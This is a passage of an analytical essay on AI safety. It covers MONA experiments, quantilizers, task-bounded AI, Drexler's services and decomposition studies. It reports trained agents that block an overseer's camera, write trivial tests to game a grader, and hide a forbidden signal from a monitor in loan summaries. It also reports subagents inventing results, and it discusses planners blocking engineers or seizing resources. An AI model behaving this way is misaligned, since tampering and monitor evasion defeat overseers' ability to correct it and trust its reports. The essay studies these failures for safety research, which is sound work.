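Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small environments, giving both methods the same feedback. In the simplest, an agent can push two boxes into a hole on a 4 × 4 grid. Each box in the hole earns 1 point and each step subtracts 0.01. The designers want only one box in the hole, and a camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both in. If the intended route takes 6 steps and the tampering route takes 15, they earn 0.94 and 1.85 points, so ordinary training favours tampering. Under MONA, blocking the camera earns nothing at that step, and the overseer prefers a move towards the hole.

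In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) reports the final figures from the team's released data. The ordinary agent tampered in 91.5 per cent of cases and did the job as intended in 7.7 per cent, while the MONA agent never tampered and did the job as intended in 99.9 per cent. In another run, Farquhar and colleagues started with an agent that always tampered, and training with MONA stopped it, so the method can remove tampering an agent has already learned as well as prevent an agent from discovering it.

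In the second environment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for correctness but was not told to check that they covered the whole problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was given a list-sorting problem and wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. It scored lower than the ordinary agent on the tests the agents wrote for themselves, but higher on hidden tests of whether the programs worked.

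In a podcast interview, Filan (2025) asked David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, why the MONA agent did not also write easy tests, since these are still correct and should score just as well. Lindner thought this was probably mainly because the scoring model gave thorough tests higher scores, even though it had not been instructed to. The team had not tried rewarding correctness alone. MONA only removes the benefit of writing easy tests, so the agent needs some other incentive to write good ones.

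The third environment tests whether an agent will hide its reasoning. A model summarises a loan application, then accepts or rejects it using only the summary. In the invented data, the applicant's nationality always indicates the right decision, while cash flow does so 70 per cent of the time. The designers want the model to ignore nationality, and a monitor penalises any hint of it in the summary. A right decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA agent scored roughly 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher without alerting the monitor, by describing the same finances more gloomily for some nationalities. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's barely changed.

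The team then had a frozen copy of the model read each loan summary and make a decision, and based the agent's approval on whether that decision was right. The hidden signals came back because the agent learned to write summaries that swayed the frozen copy. So approval has to come from what an overseer expects rather than from actual results, even though results are often the easiest feedback to collect.

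None of these environments let an agent gather resources or resist being stopped, and the two with language models lasted only two steps. They are still relevant because blocking the camera, like taking a server, is a set-up step whose benefit comes later. The results are good evidence that MONA stops training from rewarding such steps for their later benefits, but not that the method works on long, difficult jobs.

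The grid result also relied on a perfect overseer, since the researchers calculated the overseer's approval from an ideal strategy. Heath replaced this overseer with a trained model that estimated how likely each action was to lead to intended behaviour or to tampering. His best agent never tampered, but it did the job as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, against about a million in the original experiment, so the low figure may mostly reflect too little training.

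### What a single step still allows

Farquhar and colleagues prove that under MONA an agent gains nothing, when it acts, from controlling later states or rewards. It still gains from influencing the approval it is about to receive, so they advise making each step too small to do unacceptable harm. This becomes harder as systems become more capable.

Ngo objected to this kind of training in 2020. In the example that Filan recounted to Lindner, an AI is writing a book, and a person judges its first paragraph by imagining how the book will turn out. If the person imagines a bestseller and fails to notice that it will be propaganda, the paragraph earns high approval. Training then rewards the first step of a bad long-term plan, even though later rewards are not credited to that step.

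In *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah accept that there are no guarantees. A harmful plan might look best to people at every step. A system might also have goals that training never rewarded, and take an action now that commits it to pursuing them later. They think such outcomes are possible but not inevitable.

### Choosing from what people might do

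While MONA changes how a system learns, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed changing how a planner chooses actions. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, describes a system told to make money on the stock market, with a goal that gives no weight to whether the market crashes. If crashing the market makes the most money, a planner that always takes the highest-scoring action will crash it.

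Taylor's *quantilizer* (2016) starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the trades a sensible person might make, each with its probability. It ranks these actions by predicted score and keeps the best ones until their probabilities add up to a fraction q. Then it picks one of them at random, in proportion to their trusted probabilities. With q = 0.01, it picks from the best 1 per cent of what the person might have done.

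This puts a limit on harm. Let P(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The actions it keeps had a total probability of q, so it divides each of their probabilities by q to make them add up to 1. Every other action gets zero. For every action, then,

Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q.

Let c(a) be the harm an action does, in any unit, as long as it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

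Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ P(a)c(a).

The left side, the quantilizer's expected harm, is at most 1/q times the trusted person's expected harm. If the person does $20 of damage on average and q is 0.01, the quantilizer does at most $2,000 on average. If one human engineer in a million would write "100" in the chip designer's results file, a quantilizer with the same q would do so at most once in 10,000 runs, while a planner that maximises the recorded speed would do so every time.

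This works without anyone describing the harm in advance, which is a large advantage over a list of forbidden actions. A simple way to get the same bound is to have a trusted source propose 100 actions and take the one with the highest score, since no action can become more than 100 times as likely that way. *When to use quantilization*, an essay on Taylor's results, describes her proof that quantilizing gives the highest expected score possible when no action may become more than 1/q times as likely as it was.

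The problem arises with hard tasks. Suppose the trusted person's plan succeeds with probability p, and the planner can tell which plans will succeed. The planner then succeeds with probability p/q when q is at least p, so it needs q = 2p to succeed half the time. The last column below gives the resulting bound on the probability of a catastrophe that the trusted person would cause once in a million attempts.

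| Trusted person succeeds | q needed | Harm can grow by up to | Bound on chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 20 | 0.1 | 10 times | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 time in 2,000 | 0.001 | 1,000 times | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 time in 2 million | 0.000001 | 1 million times | 1 (no protection) |

In the last row, the bound no longer rules out a catastrophe, though the quantilizer won't necessarily cause one. A problem that many capable people have failed to solve probably belongs near that row or below it. This supports Yudkowsky's view that the danger comes from the work itself, because the guarantee weakens as the task gets harder, however carefully people built the planner.

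The six-step planner also shows that sampling from the best plans doesn't avoid an instrumental strategy they all share. If the trusted distribution picks among all the planner's plans at random, a quantilizer that samples from the best six always starts with two COPYs, as did every plan that reached the hard target.

Long tasks cause a further problem if the planner quantilizes each step separately. With q = 0.01, a sequence of three steps can become a million (100³) times as likely as under the trusted distribution. The planner can avoid this by choosing the whole plan at once, but then it needs a trusted distribution over whole plans, in which good long plans may be extremely rare.

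### Tasks with an end

Yudkowsky proposes building the limits into the tasks the system is given. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes a system that follows a series of orders from people, each of which it can complete with bounded effort and resources. The system can ask its user questions before and during the work. It might be easier to make safe than one that pursues long-term goals on its own.

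"Make as many paperclips as possible" is not a task in this sense, because more effort always produces more paperclips. A goal with a clear end, such as filling a cauldron, can also reward unlimited effort, because a planner can always make success a little more certain. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* uses the example of a Disney film in which Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron and it keeps pouring until the workshop floods.

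Suppose the chip designer earns 1 point if a working layout is ready by six and nothing otherwise, and maximises its expected score. Its plan has a 99 per cent chance of success. Rechecking the layout on one extra server raises this to 99.9 per cent, and a second server raises it to 99.99 per cent. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so the planner always has an incentive to add another server. Bostrom's agent that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips has the same incentive to keep checking. If half of the original 1 per cent risk is that an engineer will stop the job early, blocking the engineer raises the chance of success to 99.5 per cent.

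One remedy is to count any plan with at least a 99 per cent chance of succeeding as a full success. Extra servers then make no difference to the score, so the planner might still choose a plan that uses a thousand of them. Its designers also need to subtract points for effort, for example 0.001 points for each server and a similar amount for interfering with the engineer. With both rules in place, the original plan scores highest.

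The penalty for using resources has to cover everything the planner might use, including servers it takes without permission and any helpers it builds. The success threshold also has to suit the job. If the best acceptable plan has only a 60 per cent chance of success, a planner with a 99 per cent threshold again has a reason to take servers and block the engineer. Whoever sets the threshold must know roughly how likely the best acceptable plan is to succeed, and it may be that nobody knows this for a new and difficult problem.

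The limits must also apply to the system's internal processes. The same Arbital entry warns that an AI with a bounded task could still contain a process that tries to improve memory efficiency "as far as possible", with no natural stopping point. Arbital's *Limited AGI* discusses a related precaution, a penalty for large effects on the world, which would make a system avoid large plans. But some useful work has large effects. A penalty on every change would penalize a drug for saving a million lives, so designers would have to distinguish the changes people want from unwanted side effects.

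### Ideas an overseer can recognise

Byrnes had examined the idea behind MONA before the paper appeared, under the name process-based supervision. The term came from the research organisation Ought, whose *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* uses it to mean building systems from reasoning steps that people can understand and check directly. Byrnes learned a different version from Holden Karnofsky, who writes on AI risk, and describes it in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*. In this version, the AI may think for hours in any way, cut off from the outside world, before it proposes a step. People sometimes judge the proposal before anyone carries it out, and that judgement trains only the thinking behind that step. One of MONA's developers later confirmed that this version is the same idea as MONA.

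Byrnes agrees that the method solves the narrow problem of accidentally rewarding a system for small grabs at power, but he is less confident about the goals the system might form anyway. Hours of private thinking would train it to plan, and predicting the future would help it anticipate what its overseer will approve. It could come to care about that future and act on that concern in a situation unlike any in its training.

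Byrnes's main complaint is that such a system would be bad at its job, because it optimizes only for how its next proposal will look, not for whether the project succeeds. He compares it to someone who believes, every time he writes an email, that the world will end when he presses Send and that his boss will then judge him on that email alone.

He imagines an AI designing an aeroplane that proposes asking a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. The question might be right, but an overseer who hasn't followed the project can't tell it from many similar questions that would not help. In another example, the AI asks to spend $225 on a laser safety standard because it is unsure of the rules. The overseer can't see whether it is unsure, so training favours questions that look useful to the overseer over questions that settle the AI's doubts. His last example is move 37 from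 AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. Top players first took it for a mistake, and an overseer would not have approved it.

Byrnes thinks this drawback could be so severe that the system never does anything important. He also says his argument assumes brain-like AI and may not apply to language models. He worries that his objections have good answers he did not find.

Farquhar, Lindner and Shah accept the loss of moves like that one. They compare the strategies people understand, and can therefore judge, to the area lit by a spotlight. Other researchers try to widen the spotlight, while MONA gives the system no reason to leave it. This is a good answer to the AlphaGo example. Go has exact rules for who wins, so a strange move that wins is a good move. When the reward is only a rough guide, a strange plan that scores well may be brilliant or may exploit an error, and people may be unable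 to tell which.

MONA's developers also think the drawback is smaller than Byrnes fears, because it is often easier to judge a plan than to invent one. An overseer can ask the AI to explain itself, or spend weeks researching a single proposal during training. The AI could also carry out understandable plans much faster than people can. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval matches an expert's true prospects after each action, the trained system does at least as well as that expert. But the proof assumes that the overseer knows those prospects, which Byrnes doubts in the case of the bolts. An overseer could learn enough to judge the question by reading the whole history of the project, but this would take longer as the project grows. Farquhar and colleagues also concede that asking the AI for explanations makes single-step hacks more likely.

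Approval still restricts a planner less than quantilizing does. Unless q is tiny, a quantilizer is unlikely to choose a plan that its trusted people would almost never produce, whereas an overseer can approve a plan nobody would have thought of if its value is clear once proposed. Requiring approval should therefore reduce performance only slightly on problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, and much more on projects like the aeroplane, where only someone immersed in the work can tell a good step from a useless one. The method's developers had not tested it on a realistic long task when they published it in 2025. They advised against using it on the systems of the day, whose reward hacks people could still detect and correct.

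## Dividing hard work into bounded tasks

Byrnes's overseer couldn't judge a question about bolts without following the whole aeroplane project. *Decomposition* means splitting a problem into subtasks that different workers can do and check separately. If someone could split the aeroplane project into parts that make sense on their own, people could judge a part without following the whole project, and work on it without a long horizon or a broad plan space. If this worked for hard problems in general, many small, limited searches could solve them, and the second of the four steps would fail.

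### Services in place of an agent

The best-known version of this idea comes from Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Drexler thought researchers had borrowed their picture of superintelligence from an idealised model of human decision-making, in which a single mind chooses actions to serve its goals. He suggested looking instead at what AI systems do, which is provide services by performing tasks. His example of a safe service that could become superhuman is translation. A translator benefits from knowing a lot about the world, but its job ends when it delivers the text.

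One of these services could develop new ones whenever a task comes up that no existing system can do. The collection can then learn to do almost anything, although no single service has to. Drexler calls this "comprehensive AI services" and expects it to extend to AI research. The services could still produce agents, but he doesn't think progress depends on them.

To design a chip, one service might propose layouts for an hour, another predict their speed and a third look for faults, with an engineer choosing between the results. Drexler argues that instrumental strategies have no value for a goal with tight enough limits on time and resources. If the score also penalises resource use and side effects, a stronger optimiser will waste less. This approach, called task-scoped search, works only if the limits cover everything the service might use.

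In 2023, after GPT-4 appeared, Drexler looked back at his report. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, whereas a single language model could translate, summarise and write code. He thought the services model still fitted, because people adapt general models to particular jobs through prompts and further training. But he conceded that these models weakened his argument that a single general system would be much more complicated to build. He also thought general agents might be easier to reach than he had believed, and that people would probably build them even though he saw little extra value in them. So he was now defending services as the better choice more than predicting that they would be the only one.

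### Watches and moon landings

Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, gave the classic argument for dividing work in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, make watches of 1,000 parts, and customers keep phoning them. Tempus assembles each watch in one go, and if he puts down an unfinished one to answer the phone, it falls apart. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, then joins ten of these into a larger unit and ten larger units into a watch.

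Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a call each time either man adds a part. Tempus finishes only if he adds 1,000 parts in a row without a call, which has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Hora needs only ten in a row, and 0.99¹⁰ is about 0.90. If each addition succeeds with probability q, the average number of additions needed to get n in a row is

(q⁻ⁿ − 1)/(1 − q).

That comes to about 2.3 million for Tempus. Hora needs about 10.6 for each unit and must complete 111 units (100 small, 10 larger and the watch itself), for a total of about 1,170. Tempus therefore takes roughly 2,000 times as long. Simon's rougher estimate was 4,000.

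If the phone never rang, Hora would be slightly slower, because he would need 1,110 additions instead of 1,000. Dividing the work helps because each interruption destroys less of it, but this is possible only because the watch can be built from units of ten. Simon called a system "nearly decomposable" when the interactions inside its parts are much stronger than those between them. Many hard problems may not be like that, and a watchmaker following a design doesn't have to find out whether his problem can be divided.

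NASA had to divide up the work of the Apollo programme before anyone knew how to land on the Moon. At its peak, about 400,000 people worked on the programme. Boeing built the first stage of the rocket, North American Aviation built the second stage and the command module, Douglas built the third stage, and a laboratory at MIT designed the guidance system. Written agreements specified how the parts had to connect, so most engineers needed to know little about parts other than their own. A programme office in Washington, run from 1964 by the Air Force general Samuel Phillips, oversaw the whole programme and controlled changes that affected more than one part.

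NASA hired North American to build the command module in November 1961, before deciding how the astronauts would land on the Moon. One option was to land a single large ship and fly it home. John Houbolt, an engineer at NASA's Langley centre, campaigned for leaving the main ship in lunar orbit and sending down a small lander. NASA could hire Grumman to build the lander only after it chose this plan in July 1962. Nobody could have made that choice by studying one part alone, because it depended on the weight of fuel, the size of the rocket and the risk of docking two craft in lunar orbit.

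The boundaries between parts also caused one of the programme's worst failures. In 1965 North American raised the supply to the oxygen tank heaters from 28 to 65 volts, but the tank's maker kept switches designed for 28, and reviews at all three organisations missed the mismatch. The switches failed during work at the launch site, so the heaters overheated and damaged the wiring, and the tank exploded on Apollo 13 in 1970.

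Apollo is good evidence that teams with bounded tasks can do most of the work on a new and very hard project. It is weaker evidence that workers with narrow knowledge are enough, because its engineers had general intelligence and could notice a problem outside their assigned task and telephone someone about it. A few people at the centre also considered very different ways of doing the whole job.

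### Ten minutes each

Ought, the organisation behind process-based supervision, tested what happens when workers know much less about the whole task. It studied *factored cognition*, the idea that people can solve complex thinking tasks by repeatedly dividing them into subtasks that someone could do without knowing the larger task. This matters for AI because it is much easier to collect examples of what a person does in ten minutes than in ten years. If ten-minute subtasks were enough, developers could train a system to do them and combine many copies of it.

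Ought (2018) ran one set of trials on a web app called Relay, in which people took turns changing a shared workspace. Each person had a strict time limit, but the app didn't force anyone to divide the problem. *Solving math problems by relay* describes the trials from September to November 2018, in which each player spent ten minutes on a programming problem and then passed the code to someone who had never seen it. The groups solved some problems but were less efficient than one person working alone.

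One player recalled opening ten-page documents that listed everything earlier players had tried, with no clear next step. Reading the problem and the notes sometimes took the whole ten minutes. If one person could solve a problem in five hours, and each relay player spends eight minutes reading and two making progress, the relay needs 150 players and 25 hours of work. If reading takes all ten minutes, the relay can't solve the problem with any number of players.

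The same player made the most progress when someone had already identified a self-contained piece. One problem about prime numbers needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, and the player could write that without understanding the rest. Debugging was harder to separate because it often required understanding both the problem and the code. So dividing the problem was part of the work, and the part that ten-minute players found hard.

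An organiser of the relay later said it had not taught them much about the larger question, since the problems, the teams or the software might have caused the poor results. Defenders of factored cognition add that nobody expected a small group to solve hard problems this way. If each worker could pass on ten smaller questions, a tree seven levels deep would need 1,111,111 workers and about 185,000 hours of work. Ought couldn't run anything close to that with people. This is a fair reason not to treat the relay as a refutation, but it also means the idea had little evidence in its favour.

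Ought (2020) then tested whether people can judge an argument one step at a time. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims and backed those with quotations from the review. Another expert added quotations against the smaller claims. Each judge saw only one step, and the claim passed only if the judges found every step likely to be valid.

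Ought collected 2,722 judgments on 49 arguments, 24 of which supported true claims. With the settings that best avoided accepting false claims, the judges accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. Their accuracy was 69 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for rejecting every claim. But Ought chose those settings after seeing the results, and accuracy fell to 55 per cent with another reasonable choice.

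The mistakes often happened because relevant information was outside the step. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which made the claim look plausible. Other parts of the review showed that they were older (one had finished college, for instance), but these clues were scattered and hard to fit into a short quotation. Judges also tended to overlook missing evidence, which contributed to 8 of the 9 false claims that passed under one setting. Some true claims failed for a similar reason, since a reviewer may praise a film over a whole paragraph without writing any one sentence that shows it.

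The reviews were short and the arguments had about four steps, so the results are discouraging for checking an aeroplane this way. Ought thought deeper trees and written rebuttals would help, but it hadn't tested either.

### A million moves without an error

Dividing a task works far better when each worker needs to know very little. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for the 20 disks used in the paper. Language models working alone usually failed with more than five or six disks.

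Their system, called MAKER, gives each move to a separate call to a language model. The call receives the current position, the previous move and the rules, and returns one move and the resulting position. MAKER asks several times until one answer leads every other by k votes. If a single answer is right with probability p and has only one wrong rival, the right answer wins with probability

pᵏ/(pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

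If the model makes one error per 1,000 moves, it would make about 1,049 errors over the whole puzzle without voting. With k = 3, the chance of choosing a wrong move falls to about one in a billion, and the chance of any error in the whole puzzle falls to about one in 1,000. Meyerson and colleagues used k = 3 with GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, and the system solved the puzzle without error.

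Small steps are essential for the same reason that Hora uses small units. A call that made 1,000 moves, with a 1 per cent chance of error on each move, would be fully correct about as often as Tempus finishes a watch. Votes would then almost never agree. The expected cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per call.

Voting also depends on different calls not making the same error. MAKER discarded answers that were too long or wrongly formatted, since these often came from faulty reasoning, and this reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. Even so, one step took 18 votes, because several calls mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one.

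However, every prompt contained the method for solving the puzzle. If the last move didn't involve the smallest disk, the model moves that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it makes the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. A short computer program could follow these rules. Meyerson and colleagues supplied them on purpose, to test a system's ability to carry out a plan separately from its ability to find one. Finding this plan would not have been a serious test anyway, because the method is famous and language models usually suggest it without being given one.

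Meyerson and colleagues also ran a small trial in which the model chose the divisions. In some calls it proposed ways to split a multiplication into two simpler problems, in others it voted on the proposals, and in further calls it solved the pieces and combined them. With enough voting, the system solved every problem with five-digit numbers and 95 per cent of those with six-digit numbers. This shows that a system can divide a problem as well as solve its pieces, although schools have for centuries taught people how to split up multiplication. The researchers say it is still unknown whether some important problems have no usable division, or none that is practical to find.

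MAKER is therefore strong evidence that long tasks don't require a long-lived agent once someone has found the right way to divide them. Soares had argued that long tasks need a system that can cope with surprises, but the Towers of Hanoi contains no surprises except the model's own mistakes.

### Research that needed a new direction

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike its training data. For each question, the agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for model use, and computers for experiments. It could pass work to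 subagents, including one that reviewed the finished paper and saw nothing else. The original authors then graded the results.

The agents read the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, needing technical help only with a fault in the software that ran them. Beforehand, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

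The agents' first ideas were good, and the human authors said these resembled their own early approaches. The agents did worse once an idea failed. Both abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests that couldn't show whether the ideas worked. One had planned to explore for 42 hours but chose a method after five. The reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance and identified many of the faults that the human authors later found, but the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They could have started again by giving a new subagent the original question, but they rarely did. Both runs ended with more than half of the budget for model use unspent.

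Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software, and saw most of the same faults. This agent spent most of its money trying out ideas and ran out after about two days.

The study covers only two questions. The judges knew that AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the same questions. Some of the study's leaders acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is near. Anthropic had limited its strongest model's abilities in AI research, so the researchers could not test that model. But the reviews were not close, and the reviewing subagent, which had no stake in the human answers, agreed with the judges.

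Other systems have had results that look better. In 2025, one of three papers from Sakana AI's AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop. Kirgis and colleagues argue that this is weak evidence because a developer can submit many papers and about half of the papers accepted at NeurIPS would be rejected if a second committee reviewed them. They also list work from 2026 in which agents beat people at AI research tasks. In one case, parallel agents looked for better ways to train a strong model using supervision from a weaker one. A program could score every attempt, as in AlphaEvolve's loop, so nobody had to judge whether the project was still worth pursuing.

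The system that failed was a general agent with a broad task, free to choose its own methods, so the two rejections don't show that an open-ended agent is better than divided labour. Its subagents did their bounded jobs fairly well. In five cases a subagent invented or misreported a result, and the main agent caught it each time. But the main agent couldn't decide what the jobs should be after the first plan had failed, and a collection of bounded services would also need someone to do this.

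### Who finds the division?

Wentworth, in *Rant on Problem Factorization for Alignment* (2022), and Soares, in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), made the central objection to relying on decomposition, which is that finding the right way to divide a hard problem is itself the hard search. Once someone knows which few questions would lead to a cure for a disease, ordinary specialists may be able to answer them. But choosing those questions requires a good idea of how the disease works, and for a disease with no known cure, perhaps nobody has one.

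Most of the evidence supports this. Relay players did well after someone had found a self-contained piece, MAKER received its method in the prompt, and NASA needed people who understood the whole mission to decide to have a lander. In all three cases, the bounded work depended on a division that came from somewhere else, though none of them shows that dividing a new problem always takes an open-ended search.

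Drexler replies that high-level design already consists of distinct tasks, such as proposing designs, testing them and comparing costs, and that few of these look like the work of an agent. Choosing how to divide the work could be one more service, in which several systems propose plans, others criticise them, and people decide. Human guidance would then help make the result valuable, because people know what they want from it. Drexler also argues that a single general agent wouldn't avoid the problem, because it would have to do the same varied work and so would need much the same structure inside, where people couldn't see it.

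The second reply is correct. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested, for example, also had to divide their work. The reply removes a supposed advantage of general agents, but it doesn't narrow the search for a division. A service that plans how to cure a disease has to consider chemistry, hospitals, money and patients' behaviour, so its search is open-ended even if it has only an hour. On a problem of this kind, the second of the four steps still applies under Drexler's proposal, but in one service instead of throughout the system.

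Confining the broad search to the planning service still has a benefit, because its output is a list of jobs, and any instrumental strategy it has found must appear on that list in some form. An engineer can question a line such as "Rent 200 servers", and the service that does the renting can have a fixed budget. Yudkowsky's reply to Ngo applies here, though, because a planner good enough to find a way of dividing the work that nobody else could find may also find one whose harm nobody notices. Ought's judges missed gaps in arguments about film reviews, even though no one had designed those arguments to deceive them.

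How often the plan has to change also matters. A puzzle with a known solution can be divided into tasks once, even if it takes a million moves. A research project may need a new division after every surprising result, and each time the planning service would need access to everything learned so far. The more often the work is redivided, the more the planning service resembles the general agent it was meant to replace, and the less time people have to examine each new list of tasks. Drexler's model therefore suits work whose overall structure is known, however large, much better than work whose structure has to be discovered along the way.

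### Whether the parts can make an agent

Bounded parts can also form a system that pursues a goal. For example, the six-step planner can be divided into two services, one that doubles the number of machines and one that runs every machine for a step. Neither service plans, but a simple dispatcher can try all 64 sequences and call the services in the best one. The system begins by copying its machines, exactly as the undivided planner did. The copying service could prevent this by enforcing a limit of one COPY, but the system could then produce at most 10 units of progress, short of the hard target of 20.

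MAKER is a harmless real example. No single call to the model tracks how close the puzzle is to completion, but the system recovers from errors by calling the model again until the vote is clear. By Soares's definition, the whole system "wants" the solved puzzle more than any part does. It is harmless because the program around the model accepts only disk moves.

Drexler replies that a group of agents is not equivalent to one agent. Even if each service consistently pursues its own goal, the group need not pursue any single goal, particularly if its members compete. He also thinks people can prevent services from conspiring by using systems with different training and information, having some look for faults in others' work, and giving them no memory of earlier dealings. Meyerson and colleagues likewise expect very small tasks to make collusion harder and auditing easier.

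These are sensible precautions against services that hide things from people. But copies of the same model can fail in the same way without communicating, as they did on MAKER's 18-vote step, so a critic built from the same model as the proposer is a weaker check than it seems. A system can also cause trouble without having one consistent goal, just as a company can keep buying up its suppliers even though its departments may disagree about nearly everything.

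Drexler accepts part of this. He expects some instrumental goals to appear in systems of services because people ask for them, such as buying computers or protecting a network from attack. Others will be what he calls *tropisms*, after the way a plant grows towards light without intending to. If services that attract more users get more computing power, the system will come to contain services that are good at attracting users, although none of them plans it. He denies that this amounts to a will, and a tropism is less worrying than a planner that anticipates its overseers' next move. But it can still take resources that people would rather use for something else.

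He also acknowledges that good services would make it easier to build a dangerous general agent and would help people with bad intentions. After language models appeared, he added that they can readily act as an AI with its own goals if someone prompts them to, so a service built on one may behave like an agent even when its job doesn't require it. He had already written in the 2019 report that the conditions for preventing agent-like behaviour from emerging among services needed further study.

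## Whether broad search selects for resources and survival

Drexler's planning service and a general agent both have to search widely when nobody yet knows how to structure a job. According to the third of the four steps, such a search will find strategies like gathering resources and staying in operation.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI gave an especially strong version of this prediction in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). He imagined choosing at random among all possible plans that would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technical goal, such as fast whole-brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain as software). He thought carrying out the chosen plan would very probably kill everyone.

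Bensinger reasoned that a project this hard usually requires knowledge and technology that could do many other dangerous things. He also argued that a plan is more likely to succeed if it gathers as many resources as possible and removes threats. People's bodies, food, water and air are all resources, and people could threaten the plan by building a rival AI. He claimed only that the vast majority of successful plans are lethal.

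### A random plan that works

The argument combines a measure over plans, which sets how likely each plan is to come up, with a condition that discards every plan that fails. Bensinger's measure makes shorter plans more likely.

Suppose that each extra binary digit in a plan halves its weight. Suppose also that a modest plan for whole-brain emulation works 1 time in 1,000, while a plan that first seizes the world's laboratories works half the time but is longer. If the seizure plan is 5 digits longer, its weight falls by a factor of 32, and a plan known to have succeeded is still about 16 times as likely to be the seizure plan as the modest one. If it is 20 digits longer, a plan known to have succeeded is about 2,000 times as likely to be the modest one. A commenter on the essay made this objection without the figures, saying that a complete plan for taking over the world might be much more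 complicated than one that leaves people alone.

The shortest successful plan may be a program that searches for a way to do the job, which wouldn't need to specify how to seize anything. But the danger would then depend on how the program scores its options, which Bensinger's measure doesn't determine.

Another commenter asked why an AI would try to overpower humanity if it expected to fail or thought it would lose too much by trying. Bensinger had already assumed that the plan succeeds, so the objection about failure doesn't apply to his thought experiment. It does apply to real systems, which have to choose a plan before they know whether it will work. Someone defending the essay replied that sufficiently powerful optimisation behaves much like maximising, which is dangerous when the goal leaves out what people value. A maximiser takes the highest-scoring plan, as Yudkowsky's time machine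 does, so the risk depends on whether that plan is dangerous and much less on whether most successful plans are.

### How trained systems choose plans

Bensinger conceded in a footnote that random plans are not a good model of machine learning. He still thought they were a better model than the plans of a civilisation of brilliant humans, whose shared values and ways of thinking make their plans safer.

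Pope, who developed shard theory with Turner, objected in the discussion of *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* that any training process can be described as random sampling with some weighting. He argued that anyone predicting disaster needs to show what weighting training produces and how it differs from the one human learning produces. Another participant asked why it wasn't enough that the weightings differ, since an arbitrary one is unlikely to favour the plans people would choose. Pope replied that people also learn differently from each other without ending up with wholly opposed values, and that training on human writing makes networks learn in somewhat more human ways.

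Nora Belrose and Pope extended this objection in a 2024 essay, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They mainly criticised the argument that trained systems will probably scheme against their developers because more possible goals lead to scheming than to honest behaviour. They pointed out that the same kind of counting implies that neural networks can't learn anything general. A network that has learned to tell cats from dogs could label 1,000 new photographs in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different ways, and nearly all of these get about half the photographs wrong, but real networks do far better.

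Hubinger replied that one should count settings of a network's parameters instead of possible labellings. Simple patterns take up much more of that space, so the count correctly predicts that networks generalise. This is a good defence of counting in general, and Bensinger's measure also favours simplicity. But Bensinger applied his measure to written plans, whereas training selects networks that then produce plans. A simple network need not produce the plans that are shortest to write down.

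In *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, Turner distinguishes instrumental convergence, the claim that most *goals* favour similar actions, from Bensinger's claim that most *plans* that achieve a hard goal are dangerous. Turner argues that both depend on how an AI chooses. The world determines the alignment tax, which is the chance of success a system loses by avoiding dangerous plans. If the best safe plan works 60 per cent of the time and the best dangerous one 90 per cent, the tax is 30 percentage points. A system that ranks plans only by their chance of success will choose the dangerous plan, but one with a strong enough aversion to harm will choose the safe one.

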